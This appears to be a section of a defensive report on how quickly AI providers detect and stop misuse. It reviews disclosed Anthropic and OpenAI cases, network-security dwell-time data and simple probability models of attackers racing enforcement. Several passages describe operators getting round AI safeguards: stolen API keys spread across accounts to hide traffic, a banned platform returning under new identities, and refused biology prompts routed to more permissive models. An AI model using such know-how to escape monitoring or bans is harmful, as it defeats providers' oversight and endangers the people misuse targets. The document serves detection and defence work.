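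A provider can use these differences to decide which flagged account a reviewer opens first. If a dating fraud and a network intrusion are flagged at the same time, leaving the fraud for three more hours exposes about 220 more people to fake admirers, though some of those who lose money may get it back. In the same three hours, an intruder can take full control of a company's cloud systems and start copying its customers' records.

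## How quickly do AI providers detect and stop misuse?

When AI companies have disclosed how long a case of misuse lasted, it was usually weeks. They seldom disclose how much of that time passed before they noticed and how much passed afterwards. Outsiders therefore have to work out both periods from other dates, such as the day a fake news site published an article or the month the company announced its bans.

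### Weeks on stolen keys

Some of the clearest figures for how long misuse lasted come from attackers who used other people's API keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from organisations they had broken into. One of them used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. In that time, according to Anthropic, the attacker compromised a French retail chain, probed a digital-identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

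The lone hacktivist who published people's political histories ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A program the hacktivist had written searched publicly accessible software packages for exposed keys, tested them and spread requests across the ones that worked, so each owner's account showed only some extra traffic mixed in with its own. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. If the break-ins were evenly spaced, cutting off the keys after a week would have prevented ten or eleven of them.

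At the hypothetical attacker's rate of ten useful answers an hour, three weeks (504 hours) yields 5,040 answers, about six times the high estimate of k. A stolen key can keep working this long partly because the account belongs to an honest customer with a normal history. The provider has to cancel the key rather than ban the customer, and a thief with more keys can then switch to another.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters crew and disrupted the hacktivist's campaign, but it does not say what ended the use of the keys. Anthropic may have detected the misuse, an owner may have cancelled a key, or the attacker may have chosen to stop using them. The crew also had other ways to reach Claude, so the three weeks are best read as a minimum for how long it had access.

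### Blocked at once, banned within the month, back within days

Anthropic's fastest response in its 2026 cases came in May, when its biology classifier blocked the grant application. The application proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. No harmful answer got through, so this request had no exposure window.

Anthropic does not say when the platform that carried the request started, so how long it had been getting useful answers before the block is unknown. That period could be the larger part of W. Anthropic investigated because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. It finished the investigation and banned the associated accounts before the end of May, less than a month after the block. (Anthropic spent ten days investigating the espionage campaign that it disclosed in November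 2025.)

The platform had also made log review harder by sending its users' requests through a service with zero data retention, where nobody stores conversations after the model has answered. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't read past conversations.

The operator returned within days of the bans, so a record showing one incident closed in May would omit what followed. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using Claude through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the platform's users still reached it through partners with zero data retention. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent refused biology prompts to more permissive models, and it helped edit the chikungunya researchers' output.

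Other banned users have come back too. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a second round of bans against a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, but the traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts. For such operators, the lifespan of one account is a poor measure of how long the misuse lasted.

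### OpenAI's seven days

OpenAI is unusual in publishing a time limit for one kind of enforcement. An organisation gets an error and a warning email only after its requests to GPT-5 have repeatedly reached a high level of risk. If the high-risk requests continue, it loses access, usually seven days after the warning. This was still OpenAI's procedure as of late November 2026. OpenAI says that it currently restricts users for suspicious biological or chemical activity and that the criteria may change.

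The seven days count towards R because OpenAI has already recognised the requests as high-risk when it sends the warning. OpenAI gives no figure for D, so we can only put the exposure window for an organisation that ignores the email at D plus about a week.

How much harm an attacker can do in that week depends on how many useful answers the errors block. If they blocked 95 per cent of the 1,680 that the invented attacker could otherwise collect, 84 would still get through. That is fewer than the 100 in the invented case but more than the two dozen at the low end of the estimates for k. OpenAI doesn't say whether every high-risk request during the week gets an error.

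OpenAI can act faster when a business labels each user's requests with a code, called a safety identifier. When OpenAI is highly confident that one of those users has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier completely, and it mentions no waiting period. But the codes are optional, and OpenAI relies on the business to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an identifier, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before blocking one and may lengthen D.

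OpenAI's accounts of real cases have gaps, but they show more about how long enforcement takes than a published procedure, which shows how long a provider is prepared to wait. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI published the case in February 2026 and gave no date for the ban, so the account stayed open for between two weeks and about four and a half months after the refusal. An earlier ban would probably have prevented little, since the campaign did not depend on ChatGPT. The user's reports also gave OpenAI a detailed account of the wider operation.

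Sometimes the dates show only the minimum time that a network was active. In another case from the same publication, a network of accounts defended a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina. One user edited an article on 26 October, and another account in the network wrote comments that appeared under an Instagram post of 3 November, so the network was active for at least eight days.

### The disclosed times side by side

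Similar reasoning limits how long the misuse could have lasted in two of Anthropic's cases. In mid-May 2026, a Russian team began using Claude to write software for an attack-drone swarm. Anthropic's case studies cover operations it disrupted up to August, so the team used Claude for at most about 15 weeks. The French advertising agency's fake news sites published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the case studies cover disruptions from December onward. If Claude wrote those articles, the agency had access for at least 11 weeks.

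Anthropic says it "detected signs" of coordination on 11 September, which could mean that it noticed the signs that day or that it later traced them to that day. The 11 weeks were enforcement time if it noticed them that day, but some or all of that time was detection time if it traced them later. A provider trying to shorten the window would need to know which, because slow investigators and weak detection call for different remedies.

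The table also includes a scam network from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) as an example of a case published without usable dates.

| Source | Misuse | Disclosed or inferred time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intrusions using one stolen API key | About 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Hacktivist's intrusions using stolen keys | 1 month | Disruption, method not stated |
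| Anthropic | Chikungunya grant application | No exposure | Classifier block |
| Anthropic | Platform behind that application | Under 1 month from block to bans; earlier use unknown | Bans, but access resumed within days |
| Anthropic | Planning of bird-flu experiments | Several weeks | Ban |
| Anthropic | Drone-swarm software | At most about 15 weeks | Ban |
| Anthropic | About 70 fake news sites | At least 11 weeks | Ban |
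| OpenAI | Reports on a campaign against a Japanese politician | 2 weeks to 4½ months after a refusal | Ban |
| OpenAI | Comments defending an alleged cult leader | At least 8 days | Ban |
| OpenAI | High-risk API requests (a procedure, not a case) | Usually 7 days after a warning | Loss of access |
| OpenAI | Scams run from Cambodia | No dates for start, detection or ban | Bans |

This section omits several figures that don't measure how long misuse lasted before it was stopped. In the dating-app case, Anthropic counted messages over two weeks, but the apps may have run for much longer. Anthropic also counted over 400,000 requests in 20 days from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, but that activity may have lasted much longer too.

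In some of the published cases, someone outside the company noticed the misuse first. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scams after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. It found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service. Without these tips, D would have been longer by an unknown amount. If a provider includes such cases in its average, the average partly reflects how alert other organisations are.

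### Why the cases have no useful average

The cases that AI providers publish probably overstate how long ordinary detected misuse lasts, because an operation that had months to grow is more likely to make an interesting case study than an account that an automated system closes within minutes. Anthropic says that its case studies "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It describes a few dozen operations over about eight months, whereas it received 52,000 appeals from banned users in one half of 2025. OpenAI (2025) had reported just over 40 networks in the 20 months since it began publishing such cases, or about two a month.

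Undetected misuse biases the figures the other way. If a provider catches half its misusers within a day and never notices the rest, its recorded average detection time will be less than a day. Figures for recently launched models have a milder form of the same bias. Suppose a model has been available for 60 days, misuse begins at a steady rate, and the provider catches half the cases after one day and the other half after 50 days. By day 60, it has caught the fast half of the cases that began in the first 59 days, but the slow half only of those that began in the first 10. The slow cases make up 10 of every 69 in its records, or about 14 per cent, so the average detection time appears to be about 8 days when it is really 25.5.

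A search through past activity can distort the mix in the opposite direction, because it is more likely to catch long projects. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If projects begin at a steady rate, a 90-day project is nearly four times as likely as a one-day project to turn up in a 30-day search, because it overlaps the period if it starts within a span of 120 days rather than 31.

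Start dates are uncertain as well. The drone developers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, months before they began the weapons work. Counting from the date the accounts opened would add up to half a year to W. The operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) promoted a fake think tank whose website dated from February 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had recently banned them but didn't say when they first used ChatGPT, so they may have used it for 18 months or only a few weeks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more banned networks without giving a start, detection or ban date for either.

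### How to count cases that have no end date

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record that each of these patients survived for at least that long, and they call such cases censored. Discarding these patients, or counting them as deaths on the last day, would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

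For misuse, let S(t) be the share of attackers whom the provider still hasn't detected t hours after their first harmful answer. At each time t_i when the provider detects somebody, let n_i be the number of attackers still active and undetected just before, and d_i the number it detects then. The standard estimate, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, multiplies together the shares that escaped detection each time:

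S(t) = product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over all detection times up to t.

Suppose a provider's staff pose as misusers on ten accounts for a week. The provider detects six of the accounts, after 2, 6, 9, 20, 40 and 80 hours. Technical faults unrelated to detection end two tests early, at hours 8 and 30. The remaining two accounts are still undetected after 168 hours.

| Detection at hour | Accounts active just before | Estimated share still undetected |
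|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 80% |
| 9 | 7 | 69% |
| 20 | 6 | 57% |
| 40 | 4 | 43% |
| 80 | 3 | 29% |

At hour 9, for example, seven accounts are still active because one test has already failed. Six of the seven escape detection at that hour, so the estimated share still undetected is 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69. The median detection time is 40 hours, when this share first drops below half. A provider that looked only at the six accounts it caught would report a median of 14.5 hours.

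The curve is also more useful than an average for estimating whether an attacker will reach uplift before being stopped, which is what matters for harm. An attacker who needs 10 hours to reach uplift has about a 69 per cent chance of still being undetected by then. If enforcement takes another six hours after detection, the provider has to detect the attacker by hour 4, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 90 per cent. A mean can't be calculated because nobody knows when the provider would have caught the last two accounts. These percentages are rough because they are based on only ten accounts.

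Much of the published evidence fits this framework. The fake news sites' 11 weeks are a lower limit, and the drone developers' 15 weeks are an upper limit. The case involving the Japanese politician has both, although it is timed from a refusal. A related method fits a curve to a mixture of such limits. With so few cases, it would give a very wide range of answers, and it could not correct for how the companies chose which cases to publish.

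The method also assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to detection. Cases lost to technical faults fit this assumption, but attackers who leave may not. Some leave because they sense that the provider is about to catch them, and others because they have achieved their goal. The calculation treats both groups as people the provider might have caught later, although the second group has already succeeded. A provider therefore needs a separate count of attackers who finished undetected.

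### What a provider would have to publish

To support a claim about its response times, a provider would need to publish figures for all the misuse it acted on in a given period, broken down by type of harm:

- the estimated time of the first harmful answer, with a range where it is uncertain, and the times of the first automated flag, the decision that it was misuse and the moment a block or ban took effect
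- the number of harmful requests answered in between, over all the accounts it could link to the attacker
- how each case came to light, whether through the provider's own systems, a tip or a search of old logs
- the number of cases in which the attacker left before detection, and the number still under investigation
- how often banned users returned, and how soon
- the share of traffic that it can't review later because it keeps no record
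- the results of drills with staff posing as misusers, including the ones it missed

A provider could use these to report the share of cases it stopped within an hour, a day and a week, much as security firms publish yearly figures for dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before detection. The drills are most useful for measuring undetected misuse, because the provider knows when each one began and can count the ones it missed. But even if a provider catches all of 30 independent drills within a day, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. The drills also cover only the kinds of misuse that staff have thought of.

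If providers published exact response times, attackers could learn how long they have before a ban. A provider could reduce that risk by giving the detailed records to an outside auditor and publishing only broad ranges, such as "90 per cent within a day". An attacker with a new jailbreak would not know whether they were in the other 10 per cent.

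## What has network security learned from measuring intruders' dwell time?

For about fifteen years, security firms have measured how long intruders stay in computer networks. Their best-known figure is dwell time, which RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* defines as the time between compromise and discovery. Dwell time is similar to D, but it starts when the intruder breaks in, which may be well before any harm.

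Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time for 2025 at 14 days. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. The figure comes from the targeted attacks it handled that year, in more than 500,000 hours of work. It therefore leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered, and probably most of those that companies dealt with alone.

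A company's security team usually tracks two averages over its own incidents. Mean time to detect is the average of D. Mean time to respond is usually the average of R, although some teams measure only until someone starts work on an alert and others until the intruder is out.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting intrusions, measures attackers' speed by breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Its latest Global Threat Report gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. Attackers were 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. These figures cover intrusions that CrowdStrike's own analysts observed, a different set from those Mandiant investigated.

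### Why the median fell from 416 days to 10

Mandiant's median dwell time was 416 days in its first report, in 2011. It was 146 days in 2015, as Bruneau noted in *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016), then 24 days in 2020 and 10 days in 2023. Better detection explains only part of the fall. According to the security magazine CISO MAG, Mandiant attributed the drop from 56 days to 24 in 2020 both to improved detection and response and to a surge in ransomware and extortion.

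Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attacker has to announce the break-in to collect the money, which ends the dwell time. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) breaks down the 2024 median dwell time by who revealed the break-in. The table also shows how often each group did so.

| Who raised the alarm | Median dwell time, 2024 | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 |
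|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 10 days | 43% | 52% |
| An outside party | 26 days | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker | 5 days | 14% | 14% |

The five days in the last row measure how fast attackers worked, because the defenders in those cases did not discover the intrusion themselves. By the time a ransom note arrives, the attacker has usually locked or copied the data, yet the case counts as a quick discovery. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

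A change in the mix of cases can sharply lower the median dwell time even if defenders get no faster. Suppose an investigator handles nine spying cases in a year, with dwell times of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 days. The median is 50 days. The next year brings nine identical cases plus six ransomware attacks that the attackers announce after five days. The median of the 15 cases is 20 days, although the defenders found nobody any sooner. An AI provider's median could fall in the same way if a wave of crude spammers signed up and its filters caught them within minutes.

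A change in the mix of intruders can also make defenders look worse. Median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, even though organisations themselves found a larger share of the intruders. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Both groups benefit from staying hidden, and each had a median dwell time of 122 days.

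The longest intrusions are the hardest to measure. Those involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets attackers back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators often can't tell when or how such an intruder got in. If they took the oldest suspicious log entry as the start of the intrusion, they would record a dwell time of 90 days at most. An AI provider that deletes conversations after a fixed period would underestimate how long its slowest detections took for the same reason.

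### Earlier detection, same exposure

Detecting intruders sooner does not always mean containing them sooner. The security firm Trustwave found that the median time from intrusion to detection fell from 80.5 days in 2015 to 49 days in 2016, but the time from intrusion to containment barely changed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days*).

The most detailed measurement of both parts comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to collect its customers' passwords. For *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many fake pages load logos or scripts from the real company's servers, so the company could see when someone opened one. In the year from October 2018, it recorded 4.8 million visits from browsers it recognised as its customers'. The average attack ran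 as follows.

| Hours since the first victim's visit | Event |
|---|---|
| −1 | Somebody, probably the attacker, tests the page |
| 0 | The first victim visits |
| 8.7 | Anti-phishing organisations detect the page; 63% of victims have already visited |
| 9.7 | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success rate to 72% of its earlier level |
| 10.7 | The success rate is down to 44% |
| 15.7 | The success rate is below about 10% |
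| 21 | The last victim visits |

Detection came 41 per cent of the way through the attack, by which time nearly two-thirds of the victims had already visited the page. Browser warnings then took another seven hours to reach full strength. Because enforcement was gradual, R depends on how much protection counts as enforcement. A defender could report R as two hours, when the warnings had cut the attack's success rate by more than half, or as seven. An AI provider that rolls out a patch in stages faces the same choice and should say which point it used.

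The company had another chance to limit the damage after a customer visited a fake page. Of the customers it recognised, 7.4 per cent later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after their visit. This delay corresponds to L, the time between uplift and physical harm. Oest and colleagues used it to tell the company about tens of thousands of visits, so that it could secure the accounts. But the earliest fraud followed within an hour, too soon for a daily review to prevent.

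Most of the harm came from a small share of the attacks, with the largest tenth drawing 89 per cent of the victims. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on one web domain. Its operators, like those of similar campaigns, moved to new addresses within the same site as defenders blocked the old ones. Ending a handful of these campaigns would have helped far more people than cutting several hours from the response to a typical attack.

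Oest and colleagues' data cover attacks on a single company, and only pages that loaded something from its servers or sent victims back to its site. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, argue that this may have biased the results, since other research found that most phishing pages do not rely on the imitated company's servers. They followed 286,237 phishing addresses aimed at 1,654 brands, checking each every half hour from when it appeared on an industry list until it went offline. Because this tracking began only after detection, their data can't be used to check the 21-hour figure.

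An average can differ greatly from the typical case. The median page lasted 5.5 hours after detection, but the mean was 54 hours because a minority stayed up for weeks. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in several major browsers, took a median of 5.8 hours to include a page but a mean of 4.5 days, and Google could truthfully report either number. Safe Browsing listed only 18 per cent of the pages, and 84 per cent of those were already offline when they were listed. Similarly, an AI provider that banned accounts misusers had already abandoned would raise its count of bans without preventing any misuse.

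### What the intruder has not yet done

The median dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes, though the ratio is rough because the two figures come from different samples. Even if defenders halved the dwell time to a week, the typical intruder would still have hundreds of times as long as they need to reach a second machine.

Spreading to a second machine is an early step, though, and a defender who misses it may still prevent the theft or the ransom demand. The important comparison is again between W and the time the attacker needs. Security engineers make a similar comparison when they ask whether a protection will hold long enough for them to detect an attack and react. Sometimes the attacker needs very little time. CrowdStrike reports one intrusion in which data began leaving the network within four minutes of first access.

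In hijacked email accounts, the attacker often waits much longer. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied 159 work accounts at 111 organisations that used a Barracuda Networks security product. The logs, from late 2019 and early 2020, mixed the owner's logins with the attacker's. To separate them, the researchers used a month of earlier logins as the owner's normal pattern. They attributed a later login to the attacker if it came from a country new to the account, or from a new region on a new type of device. When they checked 20 accounts by hand, the rule was right about 94 per cent of the logins it had attributed to attackers.

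Attackers were active for at least a day in 51 per cent of the accounts and for at least a week in 37 per cent. These are minimum times, because an attacker may have had a working password before the first logged login and after the last. Some stays may have been short only because the organisation reacted quickly, so they don't show that the attackers needed less than a day.

Eleven of the accounts sent malicious emails that Barracuda's software flagged. In seven of them, the first phishing email came three days after the attacker's first login. An organisation that reviewed its logs daily and locked the account the same day would have prevented those emails, though the attacker might already have read the owner's messages. Shah and colleagues conclude that detection methods too slow to run in real time are worth developing, because extra evidence can make them more accurate and they can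 often still prevent harm. Eleven accounts are too few to estimate how often slower detection would prevent harm.

The researchers suggest that the long pauses may occur because one group steals a password and later sells it to another. In 50 of the 159 accounts, the logins before and after the longest pause came from largely different places and internet providers. In 30 of those 50, the apparent buyers opened applications at a higher rate than the thieves had. If the passwords were sold, much of the harm came after the sale, and a defender who noticed the theft before then could still have prevented it.

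That opportunity can disappear when criminals reorganise. In the network intrusions that Mandiant investigated, the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in instead of advertising the access for sale. A daily review would already have been too slow to catch the median hand-off in 2022, and by 2025 even an hourly review would have been too slow. The three-day gap may still exist for email accounts, which are a different target from networks, but an AI provider that relies on such a gap needs to keep checking that it is still there.

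### What an AI provider can and cannot see

A large online service resembles an AI provider more closely than a company network does. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a service handles a hijacked account. After some delay, the service flags the account and requires the user to solve a puzzle that is hard for a script. It may then ask for a second proof of identity, limit outgoing messages and finally suspend the account.

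The early measures need less evidence than a ban does. Halawa and colleagues trained a model to predict from one week of logins which accounts the service would flag over the following month. It identified about half of them, but the service later flagged only 18 per cent of the accounts it named. Banning every named account would lock out more than four unflagged users for each flagged one, but asking them all for a second proof of identity might be acceptable. Because the test judged the model against the service's own flags, it could not show how many hijacked accounts both the model and the service missed.

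These researchers had nearly no evidence except logins, whereas an AI provider can usually read the misuser's entire conversation, including any stated aim, unless zero data retention applies. A network defender has to find every machine and stolen password an intruder holds before shutting the intruder out. An AI provider runs the service the misuser depends on, so it can withhold the next answer as soon as it recognises the account.

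AI misuse can be harder to recognize than a network intrusion, however. An intruder has no right to be in a company's network, so any confirmed trace of one is evidence of an attack. Most AI misusers are customers using accounts they opened themselves, and a biologist or a security tester may have a good reason to ask the same question as an attacker. Stolen API keys are an exception because new requests can be compared with the rightful owner's habits, much as in the email study. Requests from a new country or an unfamiliar program could reveal the thief before anyone reads a conversation.

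The greatest difference is that an AI provider rarely sees the victim. In 2025, the attacker or an outside party alerted the organisation in 48 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and the organisation could then examine its own machines. Victims can't normally learn from a ransom note which AI model helped the attacker, so they have no reason to contact the company that runs it, and that company can't count on ransomware to reveal the misuse.

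An AI provider also lacks the information needed to draw a harm curve. Oest and colleagues could tell at what point in the attack detection came because the financial company saw both the visits to the fake pages and the fraud that followed on its customers' accounts. A provider whose model wrote one of those pages would know to the second when it delivered the code, but it would need the financial company's data to learn whether its ban came before the first victim or after the last.

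## How can the race between attacker and defender be calculated?

A provider that knows both the exposure window W and the uplift time U can compare them, but this gives only a yes-or-no answer. Engineers who protect buildings and computer networks have made the same comparison for decades, and some have turned it into a probability, which is more useful when neither time is certain.

### Time-based security

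Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought the comparison into computer security. Under this rule, a system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is the protection time, the time for which the defences hold against an attack. D and R are detection and reaction time, so the rule says that U must be longer than W.

In a later article, Schwartau applies the formula to a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in after one second and the thieves expect the police to take another two minutes to arrive, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. The owner must work out how much a thief can take in that time. Schwartau also sets P to zero for computer networks, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold. If detection takes 10 seconds, alerting somebody takes two minutes, getting that person to the machine takes five minutes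 and the repair takes two minutes, the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that these figures are optimistic for the defender. Alerting somebody can take as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

An AI provider doesn't have to set P to zero, because the attacker needs time to collect k answers. But part of that protection depends on the attacker working slowly, and a faster script can remove that part.

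### Only the time after the alarm counts

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, describes a "time race" that starts when a sensor goes off. Barriers are meant to slow the intruder after that moment, so a wall that takes an hour to climb does not help the guards if the first sensor is behind it.

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this race into a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and Bennett developed it at Sandia Laboratories, which does nuclear research for the US government. The user divides an intruder's route into tasks, each with an average duration and a spread, and marks where the sensors are. For each sensor, A is the chance that it detects the intruder and the message reaches the guards. G is the chance that the guards then arrive before the intruder finishes, treating both times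 as normally distributed. A later sensor matters only if the earlier ones failed to raise the alarm, so

P(interruption) = A₁G₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂G₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃G₃ + …

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a hypothetical saboteur attacks a nuclear site. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and nine in ten messages reach them.

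| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time | Contribution to P(interruption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside | 30% | 7.6 minutes | nearly 100% | 0.27 |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | 13% | 0.08 |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes | nearly 0% | nearly 0 |

The site has two almost perfect sensors, but the guards interrupt the saboteur only 35 per cent of the time. Raising the camera's detection rate to 80 per cent increases the chance of interruption to 75 per cent. Halving the guards' response time increases it to 91 per cent, because an alarm at the outer door then gives them enough time to reach the saboteur.

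Sandia's trainers use the term "critical detection point" for the last place where an alarm still leaves guards enough time to respond. In *Path Analysis* (2011), one of their exercises, guards who need 146 seconds have a 54 per cent chance of interrupting a saboteur. If they need only 90 seconds, the critical detection point moves one sensor later and the chance rises to 88 per cent. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 99 per cent, after which an extra fence sensor makes no difference.

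An AI attacker's critical detection point can be counted in answers. If enforcement takes R hours, the provider has to recognise the misuse before answer number

k − qR.

In the invented case, k = 100, q = 10 and enforcement takes eight hours, so the critical point is the 20th answer, which the attacker had after two hours. The automated flag came three hours later, at hour 5. If enforcement took one hour, the critical point would be the 90th answer.

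The comparison with burglary fails in one respect, because an AI misuser has the answer as soon as the provider delivers it, while a thief still has to leave the site. A theft scenario in the Sandia exercise allows 140 seconds for leaving, during which guards can still catch the thief.

### Answers against enforcement

EASI suits a short route with a few known sensors. A simpler model with only three numbers suits an attacker who sends a long series of similar requests. The rates, windows and probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative, not estimates for any real provider.

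Suppose an attacker gets useful answers at random times, at an average rate of q per hour, and enforcement arrives at a constant rate of h per hour. (Here h no longer means harm per hour.) A constant rate means that an attacker who is still active has the same chance of being stopped in the next minute, however long they have been active, and that the mean exposure window is 1/h hours. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of layered defences, suggests this assumption as a reasonable starting point when nothing indicates that attackers become easier or harder to detect over time.

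Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show how to work out which of two such random streams comes first. Merge the answers and the enforcement into one stream of events, which arrive at a rate of q + h. Each event is an answer with probability q/(q + h), independently of the events before it. The attacker reaches k answers only if the first k events are all answers, so

P(attacker gets k answers first) = (q/(q + h))^k.

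If the attacker gets ten answers an hour and the mean window is 24 hours, h is 1/24 per hour and the probability that the next event is an answer is about 0.996. The probability of a hundred answers in a row is the unrounded value raised to the hundredth power, or about 0.66.

| Mean exposure window | 10 answers an hour | 100 an hour | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 66% | 96% | 99.6% |
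| 6 hours | 19% | 85% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 0.007% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 minute | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.3% |

*Chance of getting 100 useful answers before enforcement (illustrative).*

Random variation in the length of the window can help either side. With a fixed window of 24 hours, an attacker who gets ten answers an hour would always succeed. With a random window of the same average length, about a third of such attackers fail because enforcement arrives within the first ten hours. A fixed window of six hours would always stop the attacker at 60 answers, but with a random window of that average length, 19 per cent of attackers succeed. A provider that reports a six-hour average and compares it with a ten-hour U would miss those successes.

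When enforcement events are much rarer than answers, the formula is close to e^(−U/W̄), where W̄ is the mean window. The result then depends only on the ratio of U to W̄, so if an attacker works a hundred times faster, the provider must respond a hundred times faster to keep the attacker's chance the same. When k is 100, keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a mean window no longer than about two hours if the attacker gets ten answers an hour, or about 76 seconds if the attacker gets a thousand.

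Even a small chance of success adds up over many attackers. If 1,000 people act independently, each getting ten answers an hour with a mean window of one hour before being stopped, the chance that at least one gets 100 answers is about 7 per cent.

### When each request can end the attack

In the calculation above, detection depends on how long the attacker is active. That fits a reviewer who opens files at random through the day. A classifier that checks each exchange as it happens gives the provider a new chance with every request. If each request that would otherwise get a useful answer carries an independent probability d of stopping the attacker before the answer arrives, then

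P(attacker gets k answers) = (1 − d)^k.

The rate q drops out because a faster script brings both the answers and the chances of being caught sooner, in the same proportion. With d at 5 per cent, an attacker who needs 100 answers succeeds with a probability of 0.006, whether that takes ten hours or six minutes. An attacker who needs only five succeeds with a probability of 0.77. Checking each request therefore protects well against fast attackers but poorly against those who need only a few answers.

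The table gives the value of d that keeps an attacker's chance of success at 1 per cent, including for the low and high estimates of k from the published evidence.

| Useful answers needed (k) | Required chance of a stop per request (d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 850 | 0.5% |

Speed stops mattering only if the stop is immediate. If a request merely triggers a review and the ban follows R hours later, the attacker collects about qR more answers in the meantime. To succeed, they have to avoid triggering a review only until the critical detection point, which gives them a chance of about

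(1 − d)^(k − qR).

If the attacker gets ten answers an hour and enforcement takes eight hours, the chance of getting all 100 answers is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent, instead of 0.6 per cent with immediate enforcement. At 1,000 answers an hour, the attacker gets all 100 even if the first request triggers the review and enforcement takes only six minutes.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical study of defence with limited computing resources, gives the corresponding limit for a single harmful event. If harm arrives at a constant rate α, detection at a constant rate δ and mitigation takes a fixed time R after detection, integrating over all possible detection times gives

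P(prevention) = δ/(α + δ) × e^(−αR).

Faster detection brings the fraction closer to 1 but does not change the second factor. In the study's illustration, harm takes 50 seconds on average. If mitigation also takes 50 seconds, the defender can prevent at most 37 per cent of cases, however fast detection becomes.

### How many answers get out

For harm that grows with every answer, such as messages to fraud victims, the expected number of answers matters more than the chance of reaching a threshold. At a steady rate it is q times the mean window, whatever the distribution of window lengths. With constant-rate enforcement the mean window is 1/h, so

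E(N) = q/h.

With stops triggered by requests alone, the expected number is (1 − d)/d. If both work together, each further answer has a probability of (1 − d)q/(q + h), and adding up the chances of getting at least one answer, at least two and so on gives

E(N) = (1 − d)q/(h + dq).

| Defence | 10 answers an hour | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean window of 24 hours | 240 | 24,000 |
| 5% chance of a stop per request | 19 | 19 |
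| Both | about 18 | about 19 |

*Expected useful answers before enforcement (illustrative).*

Adding the slow defence to the fast one hardly changes the average here, but it becomes valuable when the fast one fails completely against some attackers.

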